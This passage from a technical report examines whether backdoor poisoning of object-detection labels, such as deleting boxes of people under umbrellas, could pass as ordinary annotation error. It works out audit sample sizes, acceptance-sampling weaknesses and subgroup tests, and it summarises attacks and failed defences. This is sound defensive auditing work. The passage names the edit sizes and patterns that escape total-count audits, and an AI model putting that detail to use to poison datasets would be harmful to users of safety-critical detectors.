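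This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the umbrella attack, in which Zhao and colleagues made detectors miss people in over 95% of frames by editing labels alone. Dunnett and colleagues didn't test that attack. The difference in results may be due to the triggers. Dunnett and colleagues used coloured squares no more than 24 pixels wide, whereas an umbrella is large and the detectors had already learned to recognise it. The test scenes may also have been easy.

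Zhao and colleagues counted the frames in which the detector missed the person, so the criticism of mean average precision doesn't apply to them. Their relabelling results are more doubtful, because they don't state whether the detector sometimes reported a person as well as a stop sign. For an auditor, 0.4% is a realistic figure for what a poisoner might change, but it comes from one trigger and one group's own videos.

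### FLIP and other label-only attacks on classifiers

The clearest evidence that wrong labels alone can plant a backdoor comes from image classification. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) introduced an attack called FLIP and tested it mainly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The attacker changes some of the training labels but none of the pictures. After training, the attacker adds a trigger to a new picture of a truck, and the classifier labels it a deer.

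The table shows how often this worked with three triggers: a faint wave pattern across the picture, small black-and-white patches in its four corners, and three altered pixels.

| Labels changed | Share of all labels | Wave pattern | Corner patches | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
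| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

The main result has held up. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the wave-pattern attack with 1,500 changed labels, and it succeeded in 99.7% of cases on average over three training runs. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about three points. Their patch attack succeeded in only 32.4% of cases, but they put a patch in one corner instead of all four, so this isn't a fair test of the original claim.

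FLIP is also weaker against some classifiers. With the wave pattern and 1,500 changed labels, its success rate was 82% on the ResNet-18 network and 70% on VGG. Jha and colleagues tuned the labels for each network, so these figures are for an attacker who knows which network the customer will train.

The attack is efficient because of how it chooses which labels to change. Jha and colleagues compared it with labelling randomly chosen trucks as deer, which needed roughly ten times as many wrong labels. The same number of errors can therefore be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on which labels are wrong, so an auditor can't judge the danger from the count alone.

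In a classification dataset, 3% of the images is also 3% of the labels. In COCO's training set, 3% of the annotations would be about 26,000 boxes, seven times as many as in the umbrella attack. But Jha and colleagues tested FLIP only on classifiers, and detectors learn from labels differently, so there is no reason to expect that FLIP would need 3% of the boxes in a detection dataset, or that it would work there at all.

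A wrong label in CIFAR-10 affects everything the classifier learns from that picture, whereas a wrong box mainly affects the candidates that overlap it. The detector still learns the correct classes from the other boxes in the image. A classifier that outputs "deer" also can't output "truck", but a detector can report both, as it often did for Dunnett and colleagues.

FLIP would also need substantial changes to work on a detector. It searches for labels that make training on clean pictures resemble the training of a model with an ordinary backdoor. The search now chooses only a class for each picture, but for a detector it would also have to choose which boxes to leave out, which to add and where to put them.

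*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes an older attack that is closer to detection. Chen and colleagues targeted classifiers that list every category in a picture. Their trigger is a combination of categories, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and the attacker falsifies the lists for pictures that contain all three. As with the umbrella, the trigger is already in the photographs. According to Jha and colleagues, this can make a classifier miss something in the picture, report something that isn't there or give something the wrong name, the same three outcomes attackers want from a detector.

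### What the edits leave behind

Most attacks on detectors alter the training images as well as the annotations, and no labelling mistake can explain the altered images. Chan and colleagues pasted chessboard patterns between 9 and 49 pixels wide into the photographs. Luo and colleagues placed a white patch in the middle of each selected object's box, covering 1% of the box. Poisoning 5% of COCO's objects this way would add about 43,000 patches to the dataset.

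A reviewer may overlook faint patches. Chan and colleagues found that three of their four attacks still worked when they blended the pattern into the photograph at 10% strength, which made it almost invisible. A program can still find these changes if the auditor has the original images, because even a faint patch changes the image file. An annotator's oversight would not explain why a photograph with a missing box had also been altered.

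Luo and colleagues argue that their attack would pass human inspection because annotators often miss boxes, especially in images with many objects. They don't test this with reviewers, and they overlook two kinds of evidence. The patches are in the photographs, and the shrunken boxes are still in the annotation file, each with a class name and a position but no width or height. A simple check of box sizes would find all 43,000. Deleting the boxes outright, as in the version that Dunnett and colleagues tested, would remove the second kind of evidence but leave the patches.

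Some attacks change no annotations. Dunnett and colleagues also tested one such attack, by Cheng and colleagues, which adds triggers to the background of training images. In its original form, the attack made 32–38% of the objects in COCO disappear. When Dunnett and colleagues varied the size of the training triggers, it made 55–80% disappear.

*Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) describes an attacker who trains the detector and delivers it finished, so the customer may never see the poisoned data. The triggers are faint pixel changes, and the attack succeeded in 87–99.9% of cases on Pascal VOC, depending on the detector and the intended outcome. An audit of a public dataset can't rule out this kind of attack either.

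The argument that ordinary annotation errors could hide poisoning is therefore strongest for attacks that change only the labels and leave the training procedure alone, like that of Zhao and colleagues. The photographs would match the originals, and the boxes would all have normal sizes. If the labels came from a contractor, the only evidence would be up to 3,645 missing boxes, each for a person under an umbrella.

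## Whether an audit of totals would notice the extra errors

Suppose someone removes boxes from COCO's training set on the scale of the umbrella attack, about 0.42% of all annotations, and an auditor then repeats the experts' review of COCO on the poisoned images. In the original review, 13.1% of 4,666 visible objects, or about 611, had no box. The auditor could expect to find about 20 more, but the count typically varies by about 23 between random samples by chance alone, so a total of 631 would raise no suspicion.

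Checking more objects makes planted deletions easier to detect, because the number of them in a sample grows in proportion to the sample size, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the sample size.

### How many objects an auditor has to check

The number of objects needed to detect an excess over a known error rate is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the background error rate and d is the excess that the attack adds, both as fractions. The value of z₁ depends on the false alarm rate the auditor accepts on clean data, and is 1.645 for a rate of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of noticing a real attack, and is 0.842 for a power of 80%. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes the problem similarly, as a test of whether the proportion of defective items has changed from a known value.

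The sample sizes below come from putting published error rates into this formula. Neither the audits nor the attack papers report them. For deletions in COCO, the result is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.131 × 0.869 / 0.0042² ≈ 40,000

That is nearly nine times the 4,666 objects the experts reviewed. An auditor who checked only 4,666 would have a 21% chance of noticing the attack. The experts' review had a margin of error of about one point, and the smallest excess it could have detected with 80% power is 1.2 points, three times what the attack adds.

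The audit probably needs more than 40,000 objects, because the 0.42% is a share of published boxes, while the 13.1% is a share of visible objects. As a share of visible objects, the attack adds only 0.37 percentage points, which would take about 52,000 objects to detect.

The formula also treats each object as an independent draw, although missing boxes cluster in crowded images. For this reason, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend sampling whole images instead of single boxes in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. An auditor could also count faulty images instead of missing boxes, but this makes the attack harder to detect. About 35% of COCO's training images already contain an error, by the expert sorting that Kim and colleagues used. The umbrella attack changes 1.5% of the images. If a third of those were already faulty, the attack raises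 the share of faulty images by one percentage point, and the auditor would need to check about 14,700 images to notice, whereas checking 40,000 objects takes about 5,100 images.

A company could afford to check a sample of 5,100 images. At the pace and pay of the re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues, this would take about 1,700 hours and cost less than €8,000. It would be harder to know what the error rate should have been.

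### Cover for each kind of edit

Deletions are far harder to notice than insertions or changed class names, because missing boxes are already much more common than the other errors. The table shows how many objects or boxes an auditor would have to check in each dataset to notice the same excess of 0.42 points, with the background rate in parentheses.

| Dataset | Deletion | Insertion | Relabelling |
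|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 40,000 (13.1%) | 9,500 (2.8%) | 10,000 (3.0%) |
| Pascal VOC | 53,000 (18.6%) | 1,100 (0.2%) | 1,700 (0.5%) |
| KITTI | 85,000 (41.5%) | 2,200 (0.6%) | 8,500 (2.5%) |
| Cityscapes | 35,000 (11.1%) | 7,100 (2.1%) | 5,200 (1.5%) |

The deletion rates are the experts' false negative rates. The insertion rates are the shares of original boxes that reviewers rejected. These shares are minimums for COCO and KITTI, so the true sample sizes for those two datasets are larger. The relabelling rates come from the expert check of 200 class names per dataset, which found three certain errors in Cityscapes. For COCO, the estimated range is 1.4% to 6.4%, so an auditor would need to check between 4,800 and 21,000 boxes.

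For deletions in Pascal VOC and KITTI, the formula gives sample sizes larger than the datasets, which the experts' counts imply contain about 40,000 and 74,000 visible objects. The formula is meant for samples that are small compared with the dataset, and Klie and colleagues recommend the hypergeometric distribution when they aren't. The usual correction for this reduces the samples to about 23,000 and 39,000 objects, still more than half of each dataset. Most of the background rate that could hide deletions in KITTI comes from its "don't care" regions. If the auditor leaves them out, the rate falls to roughly 14% and the uncorrected sample to 43,000 objects.

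Pascal VOC has so few spurious boxes that inserted ones would have almost nothing to hide among. The formula gives a sample of only 600 boxes for detecting them, but it relies on an approximation that is unreliable when errors are this rare. One NIST criterion is that a sample should contain at least five defective items at the background rate, and 600 boxes would contain one. An exact calculation gives the 1,100 boxes in the table, with an alarm if five or more were spurious. Re-annotating Pascal VOC took about six seconds per box, so one person could check 1,100 boxes in about two hours.

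If a dataset had no ordinary errors, any wrong box would suggest tampering, and checking 380 boxes would give an 80% chance of finding at least one planted edit. Ordinary errors raise the number of boxes to check about a hundredfold for deletions in COCO, but only threefold for insertions in Pascal VOC.

Most published attacks are much larger than 0.42%, so they are easier to notice. On COCO, an auditor could detect the insertion attack in *BadDet* by checking about 1,000 boxes, its deletion attack by checking a few hundred objects, and its relabelling attacks by checking a few dozen labels. Ordinary errors therefore hide an attack's effect on the total only when the attack is as small as the one by Zhao and colleagues.

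An auditor can also count only errors that are hard to excuse, so that fewer ordinary errors hide the planted ones. In COCO, a strict count that includes only tall objects whose class most voters agreed on leaves out 83% of the missing boxes. If every planted deletion passes the same filters, the sample can be about six times smaller. If only 30% of them pass, the sample must be nearly twice as large as it would be without the filters, because the required size is inversely proportional to the square of the excess errors counted. The filters help as long as they keep more than about 40% of the planted deletions, but the auditor can't know that share in advance.

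### When nobody knows the clean rate

All these sample sizes assume that the auditor knows the background rate exactly. New labels from a contractor have no official release to compare against, so the auditor has to take a rate from somewhere else, and that rate has its own margin of error.

If the auditor estimates the background rate from n₀ clean objects and checks n suspect ones, detecting the umbrella attack in COCO requires

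1/n + 1/n₀ ≤ 1/40,000

With samples of equal size, the auditor would need 80,000 clean objects and 80,000 suspect ones. If the only clean reference is a review of 4,666 objects, no sample of the suspect data is large enough, because the uncertainty in the reference alone is about three times too large.

Differences between datasets are a bigger problem than sampling error. Pascal VOC's false negative rate is 5.5 points above COCO's, a gap 13 times the excess from the umbrella attack. Insertions would be easy to notice in a new dataset if its normal rate of spurious boxes were known to match Pascal VOC's. Without that knowledge, an auditor who finds a rate of 0.6% can't tell whether it is alarming, because it is more than three times the rate in Pascal VOC but less than a quarter of the rate in COCO.

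Even within the same dataset, the rate to compare against is uncertain, since COCO has two defensible false negative rates, 13.1% and 31.5%. The measured rate also depends on how thorough the reviewers are. If they overlook 3% of the missing boxes that the earlier reviewers would have found, the measured rate drops by 0.4 points, enough to cancel the attack's whole effect on the total.

Applying one dataset's error rate to another is especially risky in the car industry because companies label by different rules. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. A quality expert at an annotation company said there is no universal benchmark for comparing providers. Another interviewee said that every company follows its own guideline, and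 that datasets sometimes come without information about how people labelled them. Chan and colleagues at the University of Warwick proposed clear and enforceable labelling criteria that any automotive dataset could use. If suppliers adopted such criteria, the error rate measured on one dataset would be a better guide to the rate in another.

Until then, the best reference is probably a set of images from the same order, labelled under the same rules by people unconnected to the contractor and checked by the same reviewers. Even so, the auditor would need tens of thousands of objects to detect a 0.42-point difference in the rate of missing boxes.

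### Accepting a batch below an error limit

A buyer of labels often needs to know only whether a batch is good enough. Klie and colleagues propose checking this with acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The buyer inspects a random sample, accepts the whole batch if the sample contains at most c errors, and otherwise rejects it.

To choose the sample size and c, the buyer first sets two error rates, one that is acceptable (pₐ) and a higher one that is not (pᵣ). The plan then has to meet two conditions:

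P(at most c errors, if the error rate is pₐ) ≥ 1 − α

P(at most c errors, if the error rate is pᵣ) ≤ β

In acceptance sampling, the seller's risk, α, is the chance that the buyer rejects a good batch, and the buyer's risk, β, is the chance that the buyer accepts a bad one. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling needs up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with comparable guarantees. Some of the reduction comes from two-stage plans, in which the buyer draws a second sample only if the first is inconclusive.

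For example, a buyer might consider a 2% error rate acceptable and a 5% rate unacceptable, with a seller's risk of 5% and a buyer's risk of 10%. Inspecting 308 labels and accepting up to 10 errors meets both conditions. The table shows what this plan would do with four batches, assuming errors are independent.

| Ordinary errors | Planted errors | Chance that the buyer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 9% |
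| 2% | None | 95% |
| 2% | 0.42% | 87% |
| 1% | 0.42% | Over 99% |

The plan stops most batches with 5% errors, as intended. But the poisoned batch in the last row is more likely to pass than the clean one with 2% errors, because only the total number of errors determines whether a batch passes. A sample from a poisoned batch contains 1.3 planted errors on average, and about a quarter of such samples contain none. Even when an inspector marks a planted error as wrong, it counts as one of the ten permitted errors.

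An accepted batch can therefore contain any mixture of accidental and deliberate errors up to the limit. If a buyer accepted 5% errors in a dataset with as many annotations as COCO's training set, 43,000 annotations could be wrong. The umbrella attack would need about a twelfth of that number.

The international standards for acceptance sampling are meant to control average quality, not to detect sabotage. According to ISO (1999), its standard 2859-1 uses the rejection of batches to press suppliers to keep their average quality at or above an agreed limit, while capping the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional poor batch. The standard applies to "data or records" as well as to manufactured goods. The threat of rejection works on a careless supplier, who can make fewer mistakes, but a supplier who plants errors has no reason to stop as long as the batches pass.

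The 1999 standard is also mainly for a continuing series of batches. For a single batch, such as a dataset that a company orders once, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) provides separate plans based on a limiting quality. These plans don't depend on a record of earlier deliveries, but they still accept or reject a batch by its total number of defects.

### Error limits in automotive labelling

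Interviews with people who buy and produce labels for driving systems suggest that many contracts lack even a clear limit on the total number of errors. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues spoke with 19 people at five companies in the Swedish car industry between December 2021 and April 2022. The companies had no agreed definition of annotation quality. One interviewee on the buying side said it was unclear how to verify that annotations met the requested quality. Another, from a supplier, said carmakers were pushing for better-defined quality metrics but that these were very hard to come up with.

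Without a metric, buyers depend on what the labelling company tells them. One interviewee said that the company describes its process and how it guarantees quality, and that the buyer then has to accept that judgement. This may be reasonable if the company is honest, but if it is the attacker, the buyer is relying on the attacker's own description of the quality checks.

In the later interviews by Saeeda and colleagues, one interviewee said that annotation companies wanted 95% accuracy but checked it entirely by hand. It is unclear from this remark what the 95% measures. If inspectors check only whether each box in the file is right, deleted boxes can't count as errors. An accuracy target protects against deletions only if someone also searches the images for objects without boxes.

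Another interviewee said that some clients insist on boxes being placed within a margin of 10 pixels. Such a limit catches loose boxes, but an attacker can delete, insert or relabel boxes without misplacing any. Participants in the study by Heyn and colleagues saw precision as the lesser problem too. They worried more about inconsistency, such as the same type of object getting different classes from one image to the next because hundreds of annotators had read the specification differently.

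In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues also report from their interviews that deadlines or cost pressure led one team to cut manual checks from 10% of the data to 5%. The effect on an audit depends on the size of the order. In a dataset as large as COCO's training set, 5% is still about 43,000 boxes, but in an order of 100,000 objects it is 5,000. At COCO's background rate of missing boxes, the cut would raise the smallest excess the team could reliably detect in the smaller order from 0.8 to 1.2 points.

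Companies often combine their own rules with general standards, such as ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality and ISO 26262 on the safety of vehicle electronics. The figures that interviewees quoted, 95% and 10 pixels, came from suppliers and clients.

Safety requirements for datasets can miss label errors. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) show how to test a dataset under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Their three example requirements call for at least 2,200 video frames in a test set, at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation, and pedestrian examples that are no more than 70% hidden. None sets a maximum share of wrong or missing boxes. They test the second requirement by comparing the number of annotated images with the total, so a dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations.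 If someone deleted a person's box from an image but left an umbrella's, the image would still count as annotated.

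## Whether poisoned annotations follow the pattern of ordinary mistakes

The umbrella attack would remove the box of every person under an umbrella in COCO, and no other boxes. This would hardly change the total number of missing boxes, but ordinary mistakes leave only some people under umbrellas without a box. Planted deletions may therefore be easier to recognise by where they occur than by how many there are.

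### Small, crowded and doubtful objects

Penquitt and colleagues found 16,219 missing boxes in COCO's validation images, of which only 3,182 are for objects at least 40 pixels high. Small objects also account for many of the missing boxes in the other datasets, though the share varies.

| Dataset | Missing boxes | Share at least 25 pixels high | Share at least 40 pixels high |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 22,710 | 20% | 5% |
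| COCO | 16,219 | 45% | 20% |
| Pascal VOC | 3,654 | 56% | 34% |
| Cityscapes, validation images | 1,242 | 81% | 47% |

Height is a worse guide in Cityscapes, partly because its images are taller than most in COCO (1,024 pixels), so 40 pixels is a smaller fraction of the image's height.

The new annotators also had trouble with small objects. The boxes that appear only in the original files are mostly small, and many mark real objects that the re-annotation missed. The class of small objects was also less certain. Of all the missing boxes in COCO, 27% belong to objects whose class received less than 80% of the votes, compared with 16% among objects at least 40 pixels high.

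Crowding matters as well. Under COCO's crowd rule, an apple can lack a box simply because there were so many other apples.

A conspicuous object should rarely go missing in COCO, because eight workers searched each image. Lin and colleagues calculate that if each worker has at least an even chance of noticing an object, the chance that all eight miss it is at most 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. The experts who later reviewed COCO found that 13.1% of visible objects had no box, over thirty times that rate. Most of these must be objects that nearly every worker overlooks, that the crowd rule exempts, or that were lost at the next stage, where a single worker drew each outline and could report that nothing was left to draw. Of these three explanations, only the last could apply to a large person in the middle of a photograph.

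Honest class mistakes also follow a pattern, since annotators tend to confuse classes that look alike, such as cow and sheep. In the relabelling version of the umbrella attack, Zhao and colleagues relabelled people as stop signs, a mistake annotators are unlikely to make. COCO's validation images contain 75 stop signs, so the training images should have around 1,800. The attack can add as many as 3,645 more, enough to triple the class. An auditor could notice this from a table of class counts alone. The deletion version removes only about 1.4% of the people, too few to stand out in such a table.

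### Six misses in six photographs

A backdoor needs consistent edits. If half of the people under umbrellas kept their boxes, the detector would still learn to detect them, though less confidently. Wu and colleagues' detector still worked fairly well when half of its training boxes were removed at random.

Zhao and colleagues edited every pair of boxes that met their condition, regardless of size, because the condition concerns only the boxes' classes and relative positions. An attacker may not be able to leave many of these pairs unedited, because earlier attacks often failed when Dunnett and colleagues repeated them.

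Suppose an auditor labels six people under umbrellas in six different photographs and finds that none of them has a box in the published file. If ordinary mistakes affect 13.1% of objects and occur independently, the probability of this is

0.131⁶ ≈ 0.000005

or about 5 in a million. This isn't conclusive yet, because an auditor who tests enough groups will eventually find a striking one by chance. COCO's 80 classes form 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs. The order matters because a person without a box beside an umbrella is a different case from an umbrella without a box beside a person. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5% across all the pairs, the auditor divides 5% by their number:

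0.05 / 6,320 ≈ 0.0000079

Six misses in six fall below this threshold. Five in five have a probability of about 39 in a million and do not.

The umbrella attack affects 1.5% of COCO's training images, so a random sample of 400 contains about six poisoned ones, but an audit of totals needs about 5,100 images to detect the attack.

### Uneven and linked misses

The 13.1% figure is an average over all objects, and some classes are much less complete. The table gives each class's shortfall, the percentage by which the number of original boxes falls short of the number of validated ones. It also shows how many misses in a row an auditor would need to see if the shortfall were the ordinary chance of a miss.

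| Group in COCO | Ordinary chance of a miss | Misses in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| All objects, experts' count | 13% | 6 |
| Umbrellas | 22% | 8 |
| People | 34% | 11 |
| Books | 64% | 27 |
| Carrots | 82% | 59 |

Six may therefore be too few for people under umbrellas. But the 34% includes people deep inside crowds, so it is probably too high for someone standing alone in the foreground. An auditor needs the rate for people of similar size in similarly crowded scenes.

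Misses in the same image are also linked. If a worker skipped everyone in a busy market scene, six unlabelled people under umbrellas there would count as one mistake. If the six were spread over two such photographs, they would count as two independent misses, which have a probability of 1.7%. The simplest remedy is to count one person per photograph. The umbrella attack changes 1,779 images, so this still leaves many people to count. In driving datasets, neighbouring video frames repeat the same mistake, so counting one object per recording is safer.

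An auditor can avoid relying on a published error rate by comparing two groups from the same dataset. Suppose 12 people under umbrellas all lack boxes, while among 12 people of similar size in similar scenes without umbrellas, only one does. If umbrellas made no difference, the 13 missing boxes would fall among the 24 people at random, and the probability that all 12 people under umbrellas would be among them is

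12 / 2,496,144 ≈ 0.0000048

The denominator is the number of ways to choose 13 people out of 24, and the numerator is the number of those ways that include the whole umbrella group. The result falls below the threshold for 6,320 pairs. Unlike an audit of totals, this comparison doesn't need a clean reference dataset, but it does need the two groups to be alike apart from the umbrellas. If people with umbrellas tend to stand in darker or more crowded scenes, some of the difference will have a cause other than poisoning.

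### A class pair is wider than the trigger

So far the auditor has tested exactly the right group. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can only test broader groups, such as "people in photographs that contain an umbrella". Many of those people stand beside the umbrella or in the background. Zhao and colleagues show an example with three people, only one of whom meets the trigger's condition. If every photograph were like this one, the attack would delete a third of the boxes in the broader group.

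If a share s of the group meets the condition and the ordinary miss rate is b, the share of the group without a box is

s + (1 − s) × b

The table uses 13.1% for b and the threshold for 6,320 pairs. The sample sizes treat misses as independent.

| Share that meets the condition | Share without a box | Objects to check for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6 |
| 50% | 57% | 26 |
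| 25% | 35% | 90 |
| 10% | 22% | About 500 |
| 5% | 17% | About 1,800 |

Even in the last row, the auditor checks less than a twentieth of the 40,000 objects that the test of totals requires. But in the last two rows, the excess is small enough to have an innocent cause. A group with a miss rate of 17% instead of 13% may just contain slightly smaller objects.

Testing fewer pairs also helps. Zhao and colleagues chose classes whose boxes often overlap, to exclude objects that appear together only by chance. An auditor can likewise rank pairs by overlap and start with the top 100. The threshold then rises to 0.0005, and four misses out of four are enough if the group matches the trigger exactly. Testing only these pairs would not detect a trigger outside the list.

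### Why the auditor needs a fresh list of objects

The list of people to test can't come from the annotation file, because deleting a person's box also removes that person from any list made from the file. In a copy of COCO poisoned this way, a search for annotated people under umbrellas would find nobody, so the test would not detect any missing boxes.

A very suspicious auditor might notice that no annotated person stands under an umbrella, which would be odd in a training set with roughly 10,000 umbrellas, judging by the validation images. But the auditor would have to think of looking for that arrangement, and the gap disappears if the attacker deletes the umbrellas too, as Zhao and colleagues did in one version.

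The safest source is a new set of labels from people who haven't seen the old ones. At the pace of the 2026 re-annotation, marking every object of 80 classes in 400 images, with three annotators in turn, takes about 67 hours. Drawing the boxes and voting on their classes takes more time. The new labels provide the groups for all 6,320 pairs at once, although many rare pairs will have too few objects to test.

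Predictions from a detector take less work to obtain, but the detector must not be trained on the suspect data. If it learned the backdoor, it would miss the same people whose boxes are missing, and the test would find nothing. Training on one half of the dataset and checking the other doesn't solve this, because both halves contain planted edits. A detector that someone else trained on a poisoned copy has the same problem.

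Even a clean detector's list is incomplete, as Penquitt and colleagues found with KITTI's pedestrians. The omissions make the sample smaller but don't bias the comparison, unless the detector has particular trouble with people partly hidden by umbrellas. A person also has to check the predictions that match no published box, since many are the detector's own mistakes.

### Honest errors with a regular pattern

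Honest annotators can produce the same kind of pattern as an attacker. Penquitt and colleagues mention that the original COCO annotators often boxed only a few pieces of fruit in a bowl or drew one coarse box around several. In an audit by class pair, apples in photographs with bowls might look as suspicious as people with umbrellas. Books on shelves in COCO and rows of parked bicycles in Cityscapes might too.

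A tiny probability in the subgroup test therefore rules out independent accidents, but it doesn't establish intent. An auditor can also check whether the pattern persists when its innocent causes are absent. If workers left out apples because there were too many, a single large apple in a bowl should usually have a box. If people under umbrellas lack boxes even when they are alone, close to the camera and easy to see, neither size nor crowding explains the missing boxes. In Cityscapes, the auditor can check whether the missing bicycles lie inside a group label.

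Labelling rules can innocently produce patterns that still look suspicious after these checks. For example, if a guideline said to skip mostly hidden objects, one team might apply it to everyone whose head and shoulders were behind an umbrella. None of these people would have boxes, even those who were large in the image and stood alone. To find the cause, the auditor would have to read the instructions and ask the team.

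A strong pattern of missing boxes is a reason to restore them even when the auditor can't tell whether the omissions were deliberate, because the detector learns to ignore these people either way.

A single error in the suspicious group is weak evidence of poisoning. For example, one clear mistake an expert found in COCO is an extra box labelled "person" in a photograph of a woman holding an umbrella. The woman already had her own box, and the expert couldn't assign the extra one to any class.

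### Triggers that no annotation records

The subgroup test works for the umbrella attack because COCO has an umbrella class, but a trigger can also be a visual detail that the dataset doesn't annotate. In *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), the trigger is a T-shirt bought at a market, and the detector fails to report the person who wears it. The attack worked on four kinds of detector in 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. It assumes the attacker trains the model or supplies one for further training, so it isn't a label-only attack on a public dataset. Still, it shows that clothing can work as a trigger, and a COCO person annotation doesn't record what the person is wearing.

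The number of possible triggers is a smaller problem than identifying and labelling them. If an auditor tested a million different groups, the threshold would fall to 0.00000005, but at a background rate of 13.1% the probability of nine misses in nine would still be below it. Eight misses in eight would be enough for a trigger that combines three classes, such as the pedestrian, car and traffic light used in an attack on image classifiers. But someone has to think of each group and label the photographs for it, and nobody will mark every T-shirt, hat, logo and lighting condition in 118,000 images in case one of them matters.

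An auditor could collect people who appear large and unobstructed but have no box, then look for something they have in common. With a few hundred examples, a shared red T-shirt might be obvious. The search can fail if the shared feature is subtle, or if ordinary omissions greatly outnumber the planted ones.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes attackers who relabel chosen pictures without altering them, and later set off the backdoor by slightly modifying a new picture. The trigger may not be anything a person could name, so an auditor might not recognise any feature that the relabelled pictures share. This result is for classifiers, and it is unclear how well the method would transfer to bounding boxes.

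Examining the trained model might also give clues about the trigger. Zhao and colleagues tried three existing defences on their poisoned detectors, and none revealed it. One defence, Detector Cleanse, adds features of other objects to a detected box and checks whether the predicted class changes as it normally would. In a test with 30 triggered samples, it flagged 16.7% in the relabelling version of the attack and 3.3% in the deletion version. The second defence, heat maps of the image regions that influenced the detector, showed nothing unusual. The third, DJANGO, tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small fixed pattern, but the trigger here is a person's position under an umbrella. Zhao and colleagues developed the attack and had an interest in showing that it evades detection, so their tests don't rule out better defences.

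### Patterns by annotator, batch and date

Wrong annotations might also cluster by annotator and date. To check this, an auditor needs to know who drew, changed and approved each box, on what date, in which batch and under which version of the instructions. For deletions, the auditor also needs to know who looked at each image and marked nothing, because a missing box has no annotator's name attached to it.

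The standard annotation files of COCO, Pascal VOC and KITTI have no fields for any of this. COCO's makers must have had at least some of it, since they discarded all outlines from workers who consistently drew badly. They also tested the people who checked the outlines. Each checker saw 64 outlines, including four known to be bad, and had to find at least three of those four.

Tan, Isupova and colleagues (2024) write in *Bayesian Detector Combination for Object Detection with Crowdsourced Annotations* that few real detection datasets have separate labels from several annotators, and they created artificial ones to test their method. They also use real datasets, including VinDr-CXR, a set of chest X-rays. Seventeen radiologists annotated its 15,000 training images, and at least three of them labelled each image.

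Their method estimates how reliable each annotator is without knowing the right answers. It compares each annotator's boxes with a detector's predictions to estimate how far off the boxes tend to be and how often the annotator confuses one class with another. If one annotator had carried out the relabelling version of the umbrella attack, about 1.4% of the boxes that annotator labelled "person" would contain stop signs, a rate that should be close to zero for anyone honest. The method is less useful against deletions because its estimates are based on the boxes annotators drew, so leaving out a box doesn't count against them.

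Honest annotators also leave patterns in these records. While Sama was re-annotating COCO, the crowd rule changed and annotators treated tiny boxes differently. An auditor who sorted Sama's missing boxes by date or annotator would find sudden changes that had nothing to do with an attack.

### Careless workers and malicious ones

Careless workers are fairly easy to catch when several people label the same item. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight workers labelled each Reddit post by its stance on Brexit. In the first two batches of 1,000 posts, agreement was 0.746 and 0.710, well below the expected 0.7975, because several prolific workers were labelling posts without reading them. The researchers calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven, removed the work of anyone below 25%, and had the posts labelled again. Agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

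The paper calls these workers malicious, but they seem to have wanted to make quick money rather than to cause a particular error. By contrast, a poisoner who worked honestly except on photographs of people under umbrellas would depart from the instructions in only 1.5% of COCO's images, and would easily pass a test of average agreement. If the poisoned images were spread evenly, each batch of 1,000 would contain about 15 of them, so no batch would stand out.

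Other research does consider deliberate sabotage. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) models workers' skill separately from their intentions, and one of its two methods identifies skilled, honest workers mainly by their tendency to agree with each other. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues, 2016) and *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) also propose ways to find adversarial workers.

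*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a group of 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. The best methods for combining labels kept their accuracy until about 35% of the workers were saboteurs, though their results became more erratic. But those saboteurs were trying to damage the labels in general, and a poisoner who needs only one kind of error gives such methods much less evidence of sabotage.

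Theoretical work points to the same difficulty. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a manager can select good items even if many raters are malicious, by checking a number of items that doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. But if at most a share ε of the selected items may be bad, the manager's work grows with 1/ε² and each worker's with 1/ε⁴. To exclude an attack on 0.42% of the annotations, ε has to be below 0.0042. At that threshold, 1/ε² is about 57,000 and 1/ε⁴ is about 3 billion. These aren't exact workloads, because the formulas leave out constants and other factors, but such a guarantee is clearly impractical for a dataset with 860,001 annotations.

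A single labeller would struggle to carry out the umbrella attack. Its success levelled off when about 0.9% of the training images were poisoned, or roughly 1,065 of the 1,779 that show the trigger. If images are assigned to workers at random, one person would have to annotate about 60% of the dataset to reach that many. A smaller share might still have some effect, and a more common trigger would require less access, but a contractor who handles the whole order is the more likely attacker. The contractor also keeps the records of who labelled what and could falsify them, so those records are most useful against a few dishonest workers at an honest company.

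### Poisoning without a trigger

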